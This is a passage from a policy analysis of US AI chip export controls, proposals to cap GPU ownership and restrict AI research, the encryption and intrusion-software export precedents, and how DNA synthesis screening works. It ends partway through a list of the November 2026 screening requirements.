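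Officials described the rules as aimed at rival states. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said they would keep the most advanced AI away from "our foreign adversaries". CSIS says the caps on friendly countries were meant to reduce the surplus of chips that could reach China, and that the rule was meant to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade lawyers' summary, uses the broader phrase "malicious actors". That could include terrorists and criminals, but country quotas do little to stop a criminal in a country with plenty of chips.

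Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The chip industry's trade association complained in SIA (2025) that the rule put quotas on mainstream computing products, including consumer ones, "regardless of use case or cluster size". The complaint about use was fair, because the quotas counted chips whatever their purpose, but the complaint about size looks overstated, since a buyer could order a thousand H100s without a licence. Both objectors had a commercial interest in selling more chips.

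CSIS worried less about the sellers than about countries in the middle group, which might look for suppliers outside American control. Malaysia stood to lose the most. Its data-centre capacity had been on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that.

The rule was the most sweeping chip restriction any government had published, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. That month, amid protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

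### Licensed sales to China since January 2026

The next change, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), loosened the controls on China. BIS had presumed it would refuse every application to export restricted chips to China or Macau. Since 15 January 2026, it has judged applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

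Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as an H100 but better memory. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, and its TPP of 20,919 suggests that BIS set the limit just above it. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

The conditions mostly protect American customers and American technology:

- The exports must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
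- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and can refuse any of them, so the policy doesn't guarantee any sales. China is still barred from getting the fastest American chips, but a Chinese company can now lawfully own H200s if BIS approves. It would be odd to justify that policy as a safeguard against misuse while arguing that a private American should not own nine comparable chips. The two positions are consistent only if they have different aims, and BIS says its policy aims to maintain American leadership in AI.

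### The November 2026 rule

A company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. A data centre in Malaysia could import H100s and sell time on them to a company in Shanghai, and BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not in itself an export. In mid-November 2026, BIS changed its position with a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an "interim final rule", which means it applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

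BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Its announcement refers to "super intelligence" chips because the US government has used that term for AI since an executive order in September, as NPR explains.

The central provision covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or will do so. In H100s, that is

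$$12{,}000{,}000 \div 15{,}832 \approx 758$$

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same number, equivalent to 95 servers with eight chips each, and calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s would also exceed the limit. At 30,000 dollars per H100, the chips would cost about 23 million dollars. No hobbyist has that many, but the installation would be small by industry standards. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 of the older A100s, about ten times the limit.

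WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, because the Diffusion Rule let a company buy more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is imperfect, since the Diffusion Rule's allowance limited what one recipient could import in a year, while the new threshold limits how much a data centre can rent to companies from listed countries.

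Suppose a Malaysian company runs 2,000 H100s and rents 500 to one Chinese firm and 300 to another. Together, the two firms have access to about 12.7 million TPP, so anyone who knowingly supplies the data centre with more chips needs a licence. Moving the second firm's 300 chips to another site wouldn't remove this requirement if the two sites were linked and shared their workloads, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. If the Malaysian company had started with only local customers and taken on the Chinese firms later, it would have needed permission for the change, even though it already had the chips.

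#### Customer checks and the exemption for recommendations

A supplier can't avoid the licence by not asking who the customers are. Under US export law, a supplier "knows" of a prohibited use even if it is only aware of a high probability of one. BIS expects suppliers to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, which must show whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

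The licence requirement also covers a data centre whose customer comes from an unlisted country but uses the chips to train AI models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the supplier may therefore need to know which companies the data centre's customers serve.

Data centres that already provided this much computing to companies from listed countries have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence to continue. BIS will judge applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't said which factors it will consider.

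The licence requirement does not apply if the data centre provides computing only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content to users, and someone reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. Online shops and social media companies could benefit. This part of the rule comes closest to separating harmless uses from harmful ones, but matrix multiplication looks much the same in a recommender as in a chatbot, so BIS will have to rely heavily on what companies report and on checks of the software they run.

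#### Five more countries

The rule also requires licences for restricted chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk of diversion. Exports to about 45 countries now need licences. For these five countries, the requirement covers every buyer and use, with an exclusion for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. A supplier who relies on this exclusion must send BIS monthly reports on the chips and the parties involved (National Law Review, 2026).

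Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval and exempts certain companies. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. These provisions also affect some friendly countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its controls on the trained parameters of AI models. BIS had not been enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so this changes little in practice.

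#### Is the rule lawful?

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS authority over exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip that stays in place does not fit easily into these categories, and WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS partly addresses this by treating a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer of the chip within a foreign country, which the law covers.

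BIS also claims that some of the rentals were never legal. A 2023 provision requires a licence to send chips abroad "for an entity" based in a listed country. BIS now argues that this has always included a remote customer who uses more than half of a data centre's computing. Because the test depends on the share used, not the amount, it could apply even to a small data centre. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and companies that relied on its earlier advice will probably agree.

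The Chinese government objected for a different reason. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and said it interfered with China's trade with other countries, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

### Bills before Congress

Congress could settle the question of BIS's authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. BIS had urged Congress to pass the act, which makes it harder to argue that existing law was already sufficient.

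Three other bills would tighten controls. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act aims to track exported chips so that the government can detect diversion. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on what their companies sell to Chinese chipmakers. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that senators were still considering proposals of all three kinds in mid-November 2026. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

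All four bills concern foreign access to American technology. None would limit the number of GPUs that an American may own.

### Proposals that would reach private owners

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want such a limit. They would let no one, whatever their nationality or intentions, own more than the equivalent of eight of the most advanced 2024 GPUs without monitoring. They set the cap so low because they think nobody knows how much computing it takes to create an AI that could wipe out humanity.

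The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has a similar aim and sets several limits:

- Clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in facilities that inspectors can monitor.
- Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model.
- Nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model.
- Developers would have to report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance.

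CSIS estimates that training models such as GPT-4 took around 10²⁵ FLOP, so the draft would prohibit training runs a tenth as large as GPT-4's, which OpenAI finished in 2022.

The limit on clusters makes the limit on training easier to enforce. In practice, chips might reach 40% of their peak speed in a training run. Sixteen H100s working with 16-bit numbers would then perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and would need

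$$\frac{10^{24}}{6.3 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about five years to reach the training limit. Someone with fewer chips would need even longer, so inspectors could reasonably leave small clusters alone. This reasoning depends on training methods staying about as efficient as they are now, which is one reason why the draft also restricts some AI research.

With 757 H100s, just under the November threshold, the training run would take about 39 days. MIRI's draft would make that run illegal for anyone in any country that signed. Under the US rules, a Chinese company could do it in a foreign data centre without crossing the 12-million limit, and an American company could use as many chips as it liked.

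### Who is restricted, and why?

| Measure | Status | Target | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences since 2022 | In force | Listed countries and their companies; other buyers in about 45 countries | Limit China's military and surveillance technology |
| AI Diffusion Rule | BIS never enforced it and has now withdrawn it | Large buyers in most countries | Keep chips from China and the most advanced AI in allied countries |
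| January 2026 licence policy | In force | Buyers in China and Macau of chips up to the H200 class | Allow some sales while protecting US supply and leadership |
| November 2026 data-centre rule | In force | Foreign data centres that serve companies from listed countries | Stop those companies from renting what they can't buy |
| Four bills in Congress | Not law as of mid-November 2026 | Mainly China, exporters and allied suppliers | Strengthen the export controls |
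| Eight-GPU possession limit | Proposal | Any private owner | Prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Proposal | Clusters above 16 H100s and large training runs | Prevent the premature creation of superintelligence |

The rules in force thus mostly target rival states and their companies, and no country appears to have passed a law that caps how many GPUs a private person may own. But the rules also burden other buyers. A Brazilian hospital that wants a single H100 for medical research now depends on its supplier getting a licence, although nobody suspects the hospital of anything. The requirement is meant to keep chips from being resold, and BIS can't easily tell in advance which buyers would resell them.

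The rules leave large gaps in preventing misuse because they are based on where a buyer is, where its parent company has its headquarters, and how much computing it uses. These are weak indicators of whether someone intends to cause harm. A fraudster in London or an American extremist can buy or rent a GPU. The November rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because their chips have never left the country.

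The controls may still reduce some misuse by a hostile government, if they leave it with fewer or weaker AI models to use against others. They also give regulators some of the tools they would need for a broader restriction, including a standard measure of chip performance, checks on customers and reports of who receives which chips. A limit on possession would require regulators to extend these checks to domestic sales, which currently need no export licence in the United States.

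## Can linear algebra software be restricted?

An AI chip is useless without software that tells it which matrices to multiply, so a government could in principle restrict the software instead of the chip. But the phrase "restricting linear algebra" lumps together at least five different things:

| Kind | Who distributes it | Already public? | Government restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General libraries, such as BLAS and NumPy | Universities, companies and volunteers | Yes, including the source code | None aimed at them |
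| Vendor software for GPUs, such as CUDA | The chip maker, here Nvidia | Free to download, but mostly not open source | None aimed at it |
| AI frameworks, such as PyTorch | A foundation that Meta and other companies support | Yes, including the source code | None aimed at them |
| Research on more efficient algorithms | Universities and AI companies | Much of it, though companies keep some secret | MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit some |
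| Trained model weights | The model's developer | Open-weight models yes, closed models no | A US export control from January 2025 to November 2026, which BIS never enforced |

BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) is a standard set of routines from the 1970s. Python programmers can use such routines with a single line of code through NumPy. NumPy usually comes with OpenBLAS, a version of BLAS that began at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A US ban on exporting OpenBLAS to China would therefore mostly stop users there from downloading it from American websites.

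The underlying procedure is also very short. If C starts out full of zeros, these four lines multiply two square matrices, A and B, with n rows each:

```
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(n):
        for k in range(n):
            C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j]
```

A first-year student could write basic matrix multiplication code from memory. Linear algebra libraries are valuable because they do the same calculations many times faster, but someone who only wants to run a trained model can use slower code. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines that runs small versions of Meta's Llama 2 design without PyTorch, CUDA or BLAS.

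Withholding CUDA would add little to withholding Nvidia GPUs, because the software is of little use without one. Millions of computers also already have a copy, and AMD and Huawei supply their own software for their own chips. CUDA still looks like the best candidate for a software restriction, since one company distributes it and could ask users to identify themselves. A chip maker could go further and sell chips that work only with a key it has to renew. Regulators already have some experience with software keys, since BIS clarified in December 2024 how export controls apply to them, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

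### Published software and "associated" software

US export law would hinder a broader restriction. The regulations that BIS enforces exclude most software and technical information that is "published", meaning that anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely. Anything posted on a public website counts as published. The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted any secrecy restrictions.

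NumPy and PyTorch are published in this sense, so their developers need no export licence to let someone in Beijing download them. CUDA's status is less clear, because it costs nothing but Nvidia's terms limit how users may redistribute it. The exclusion depends on whether something is public, not on how dangerous it is, so a company that may need an export licence to send a secret program abroad would not need one if it published the program.

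The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and "associated software and technology", a phrase that National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight both use. The software and technology entries that the US control list pairs with these chips mainly cover what a company needs to design or manufacture them. They can include a program for laying out a new AI chip, but they generally don't include programs that customers run on a finished chip, such as PyTorch, although the quoted phrase sounds broad enough to do so.

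Chip-design software is easier to restrict than NumPy, because three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) dominate the market and their customers depend on paid licences and updates. In May 2025, BIS told all three that they needed an export licence to sell to China. It lifted the restriction about six weeks later as part of a trade deal.

Congress could change the law. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban exports of AI technology to China and joint AI research with Chinese companies. Like the chip controls, it targeted China rather than misuse by private people.

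### The control on model weights

A developer can keep the only copies of a model's weights on its own servers, which makes weights easier to withhold than a library or a published paper. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first US export control on model weights, under classification number 4E091. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS didn't think any existing model met the criteria but expected some soon would, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

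Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS planned to approve applications for 18 allies and apply a presumption of refusal to all other countries, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. The control would also have covered foreign models trained on certain chips subject to US export law.

Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model that had taken less computation to train than the largest published one. If *C* is the computation behind the largest published model, a licence was necessary only above

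$$\max(10^{26},\ C)$$

Suppose a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival could then have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without a licence. The rival could also have trained the published model further in secret, as long as the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. An extra 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have been allowed, even though the resulting model would have had more training than any published model.

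These exemptions made sense for a control meant to preserve a lead over China, because withholding what China could already download would not have helped. But the control would have done nothing about misuse of open-weight models, and each stronger open release would have raised the threshold for controlling closed ones.

BIS never tested the control in practice, because it abandoned the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply. The November 2026 rule then formally removed 4E091 and its extension to foreign models. This history does not show whether a control on weights would work. The licence requirement had no effect on thieves in any case, because they would not apply for a licence.

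### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government has tried to restrict mathematical software before. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and until 1996 the government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Netscape, an early browser company, therefore released its browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker has to try, so the American version was

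$$2^{128-40} = 2^{88} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$$

times harder to break by trial and error. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message encrypted with the weak version in eight days, using ordinary workstations and a few larger machines.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. When the State Department told him he needed a licence, he sued. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals panel also ruled for him, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore did not settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it did.

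Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption licensing, told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code without a licence, but would need one to export the chapter electronically. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling left room for restrictions, since a court could still consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for them. The judges sent Junger's case back to the lower court.

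By then the government had largely given up restricting encryption exports. In January 2000 it let people export publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the authorities, and in 2021 it dropped the notification requirement for most such code. The lawsuits probably helped, but American companies were also losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops needed strong encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites fall back on the weak encryption once made for export.

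The comparison with AI works well for NumPy, PyTorch and published algorithms. People everywhere have copies, foreign programmers can write their own, and a US restriction on publishing source code would face the arguments that Bernstein and Junger made.

The free-speech argument is weaker for model weights. A programmer can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights that way. The *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, deserves the same protection as source code. Weights look more like object code, so a developer would find it hard to rely on these cases.

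The comparison with encryption also fails for training large models. Anyone with a home computer could download and use an encryption program, but training a frontier model with PyTorch requires thousands of expensive chips. The failure of encryption controls is therefore a good reason to expect controls on AI software to fail, but it is little evidence about controls on hardware.

### Intrusion software and the researchers it caught

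The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use items, which each member then controls under its own laws. In December 2013, the group added tools connected with "intrusion software" after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls this the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. The 2013 control may not be the closest, since Wassenaar's list had included encryption software since the 1990s.

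The members defined intrusion software as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and then to take data, change data or make a program follow outside instructions. They controlled systems for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technical information needed to develop it. They left the software itself uncontrolled to try to spare researchers.

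Security researchers objected that they shared this very information with one another. Someone who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a small program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the maker an explanation. If the maker is abroad, the explanation could be a controlled export, and waiting for a licence would leave every user of the phone exposed.

BIS proposed its version of the control in May 2015. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Japan already had its own version, which led HP to withdraw that year from a Tokyo contest that gave hackers prizes for finding product flaws, which the organisers then reported to the makers. BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and shelved its proposal. The United States then returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the control, with the security researcher Katie Moussouris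 among its advisers.

In December 2017 the members exempted technical information that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also excluded software limited to installing updates with the owner's permission. The amended control took effect in the United States in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Italy had given Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, a general licence to export its products, but revoked it in 2016, the year after leaked emails exposed the company's customers.

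AI poses the same difficulty wherever attackers and defenders use the same tool. A rule that restricted models that can find software flaws would also restrict the people who fix those flaws. The 2013 control suggests that officials can easily miss this, even when they are trying to protect researchers.

Commercial spyware is a finished product that a few companies sell to customers they know, so a government can refuse a licence for a particular sale. General linear algebra libraries, by contrast, have no harmful version to single out. Closed model weights are more like spyware, because a small number of companies hold them. The 4E091 control on these weights used a threshold for the amount of training instead of defining harmful functions. The threshold is much easier to apply, although the amount of training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

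### Did officials threaten to classify mathematics?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, endorsed Donald Trump on a podcast in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, described telling Biden administration officials that regulating AI as a technology, instead of regulating its applications, might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. According to Andreessen, who said he was repeating the reply verbatim, the officials answered that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and would "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

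He added that he couldn't tolerate the thought of "linear algebra being declared a state secret". So by his account, the officials spoke of areas of mathematics in general, and linear algebra was his example.

Andreessen told a similar story to the journalist Bari Weiss that December. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reports that Andreessen and Horowitz had said they met White House officials including chief of staff Jeff Zients and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. Their account does not show that Zients or Sullivan made the remark.

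Nobody else at the meetings seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the sentence about mathematics. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied "True" when a video of Andreessen's comments resurfaced in March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. Sacks did not work for the Biden administration, so his reply is not independent evidence.

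An official could well have said something like this, because there is a nuclear precedent. As Scher and colleagues explain, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing atomic weapons and producing their materials secret by default, even if a private person worked it out. But nuclear physics remained a university subject. Courts have also not settled whether the act's secrecy provisions violate the First Amendment. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

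Doing the same for AI would probably take a new law. Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the executive order behind it forbids officials from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The Invention Secrecy Act does let the government stop private inventors from disclosing the contents of their patent applications, and officials have used it hundreds of times on cryptography. Even a new law could only keep new results secret, because linear algebra is already in university libraries.

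Fortune reported in November 2024 that Dario Amodei had attacked Andreessen's broader argument that governments shouldn't regulate AI because it is "just math". He has a point, since missile guidance software is also math and governments restrict it without restricting algebra.

### The proposal to restrict AI research

The closest thing to a serious proposal for restricting the mathematics of AI is in MIRI's draft agreement, alongside its limits on chips and training runs. It would leave NumPy and existing textbooks alone. Scher and colleagues want to restrict new research that would bring the world materially closer to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Their examples include:

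- training methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation it needs;
- ways to train such systems across many sites, outside monitored facilities;
- better AI chips and better methods of making them.

An international body would decide which restricted research governments should monitor and which they should prohibit. Countries could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

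Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they think the chip limits would fail without them. As algorithms improve, a developer needs fewer chips to train an equally capable model, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, eventually including people's home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, the measures against superintelligence would have to be more burdensome and would still fail sooner. On this view, limiting the work of a fairly small number of researchers would avoid the need to monitor everyone's computer.

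It would be hard to decide which linear algebra a restriction should cover. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, though it needs more additions. The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to the blocks of a large matrix. His method is pure linear algebra, but a better version could make AI training cheaper.

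In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, had made one matrix multiplication routine 23% faster and so shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. A regulator would hardly call 1% dramatic. But a hundred such improvements in a row would leave

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

of the original training time, a cut of almost two thirds. If the regulator permits each small step, the ban won't stop the gradual progress that Scher and colleagues worry about. If it prohibits them, it will have to police a good deal of ordinary numerical computing. In Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the draft's lead author acknowledges how difficult it is to distinguish benign from dangerous AI work.

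Enforcement would be difficult too. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s is half the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. Researchers would be easier to detect once they tested their ideas at scale, which they often have to do because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

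People may be easier to monitor than chips. Scher estimates that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, though monitoring them would help less once AI systems could do the research themselves. He lists 28 possible measures, including protected channels for whistleblowers, resident auditors, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors and sting operations. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. He warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

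*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to such worries in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, arguing that banning one more technology would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. The comparison is only partly convincing, because arms treaties mostly bind governments and their weapons programmes, whereas this ban would also limit what private people may teach and publish. In the United States, it would raise the same First Amendment questions as the encryption rules, and a treaty would not remove them because it can't override the Constitution.

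A research ban would also be slow to reduce misuse. It could delay the point at which a few ordinary GPUs are enough to train or run a model with a dangerous capability but, like a limit on training, it would not affect the models that people already have.

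## How does DNA synthesis screening work, and what does it miss?

Customers order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T, and receive the DNA by post. Each letter stands for one nucleotide, the unit in which suppliers measure length. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus chemically, without a natural sample. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private developers responded with screening software in the mid-2000s and the US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. Between those two steps, several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to screen both orders and customers.

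### From order to shipment

Companies differ in the details, but *Screening State of Play* draws a common procedure from 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the trade. Together with the reporting and record-keeping that newer policies call for, it goes like this:

1. The supplier verifies who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation with a legitimate use for synthetic DNA. Some suppliers do this before they accept an order at all.
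2. Software compares the sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and flags the order if one of them is the best match.
3. A member of staff reviews the flag and contacts the customer, who may have to explain the work, show that the laboratory can handle the material safely or produce an export licence.
4. The supplier makes the DNA or refuses the order, and reports it to the authorities if the suspicion remains.
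5. The supplier keeps a record of the customer, the sequence and the decision, so that investigators can later trace the material.

An order for the jellyfish gene that biologists use as a glowing marker would pass the second step immediately. If a vaccine researcher ordered a gene from a regulated virus, the provider would probably flag the order, call the researcher and then ship the DNA, because the research is legal and useful. Most of the skill is in distinguishing this researcher from a customer who places the same order for a harmful purpose.

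The software also raises many false alarms, partly because dangerous microbes share a lot of ordinary genes with harmless ones. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, suppliers flag about 5% of orders, and reviewing one flag can take several hours. A supplier with 100,000 orders a year would have 5,000 flags to review. At three hours each, that would require about eight full-time reviewers.

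Screening would work better with a better list of sequences to flag. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank, says no government has specified these sequences in enough detail, so suppliers work from different databases. A supplier that flags too much loses honest customers, while one that flags too little may face penalties once screening becomes compulsory. A voluntary consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk in the hope that regulators will adopt its standard.

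*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, a program that checks a customer's sequence and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied" in less time than most web pages take to load. It also issues a signed, dated certificate that the check took place. Its design keeps the sequence confidential, which matters to companies whose sequences are trade secrets.

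### Why check at the supplier?

Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the essay, so they are not neutral. But they and their research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA.

Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, whereas an attacker who can't get a particular laboratory animal, for example, can switch to a pathogen that doesn't require it. Unlike an order for petri dishes, a DNA order also shows what the customer wants to make. Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so the market is fairly concentrated. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers worldwide, with about 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, so three sets of rules could cover more than two thirds of them.

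Shorter pieces of DNA are harder to screen. Up to five times as many manufacturers make them as make longer pieces, and a short piece gives less information about what it is for.

Benchtop synthesizers weaken the control point in a different way. They make DNA on demand in the customer's laboratory, so no outside company sees the individual orders after the sale. Unless the machine checks each job before running it, the seller's only chance to refuse comes before the customer has requested any DNA, whereas a supplier of finished DNA can turn down one suspicious sequence from an otherwise good customer.

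Few of these machines exist so far, but they are getting better at making long sequences. Manufacturers could build in access controls and screening now, which would be much easier than changing thousands of machines later. IFP knows of nobody who works full-time on securing them, even though the field expects them to spread.

### The open letter of June 2026

Scholars at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, helped to organise the open letter of June 2026. It asked Congress to require DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to carry out screening and keep records. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed it. So did executives of companies that would have to do the screening, including Emily Leproust, who runs the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience.

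The more surprising signatories often oppose restrictions on AI. One is Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that argues against treating AI as a coming superintelligence. Another is Dean Ball, who argued in 2024 for controlling laboratory supplies instead of AI, as discussed earlier.

The signatories could agree on screening because the case for it does not depend on a view about AI. They call the evidence on present biosecurity threats "genuinely mixed" and point out that scientists recognised the danger of synthetic DNA decades ago. Someone who expects chatbots to add little to biological risk can still want a supplier to ask why a stranger is ordering part of a dangerous virus. A cap on GPUs has no comparable support because it makes sense mainly to people who already fear what AI will do.

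Some signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. ChinaTalk observes that screening burdens DNA suppliers but hardly burdens AI developers. Large suppliers already screen, and a legal requirement would impose the same costs on cheaper rivals. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support screening but warn that the rules could entrench big companies. Commercial interest doesn't explain why Kapoor or Ball signed, and it doesn't make the policy wrong. Signing also didn't commit anyone to the view that screening can replace controls on AI.

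### The White House policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. ("Nucleic acid" covers RNA as well as DNA.) President Trump had ordered the policy in May 2025 and wanted it within 90 days, so it came 15 months late. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration framework under which suppliers simply attested that they screened.

Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI, sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

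- It has to put orders of 50 nucleotides or more through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified.
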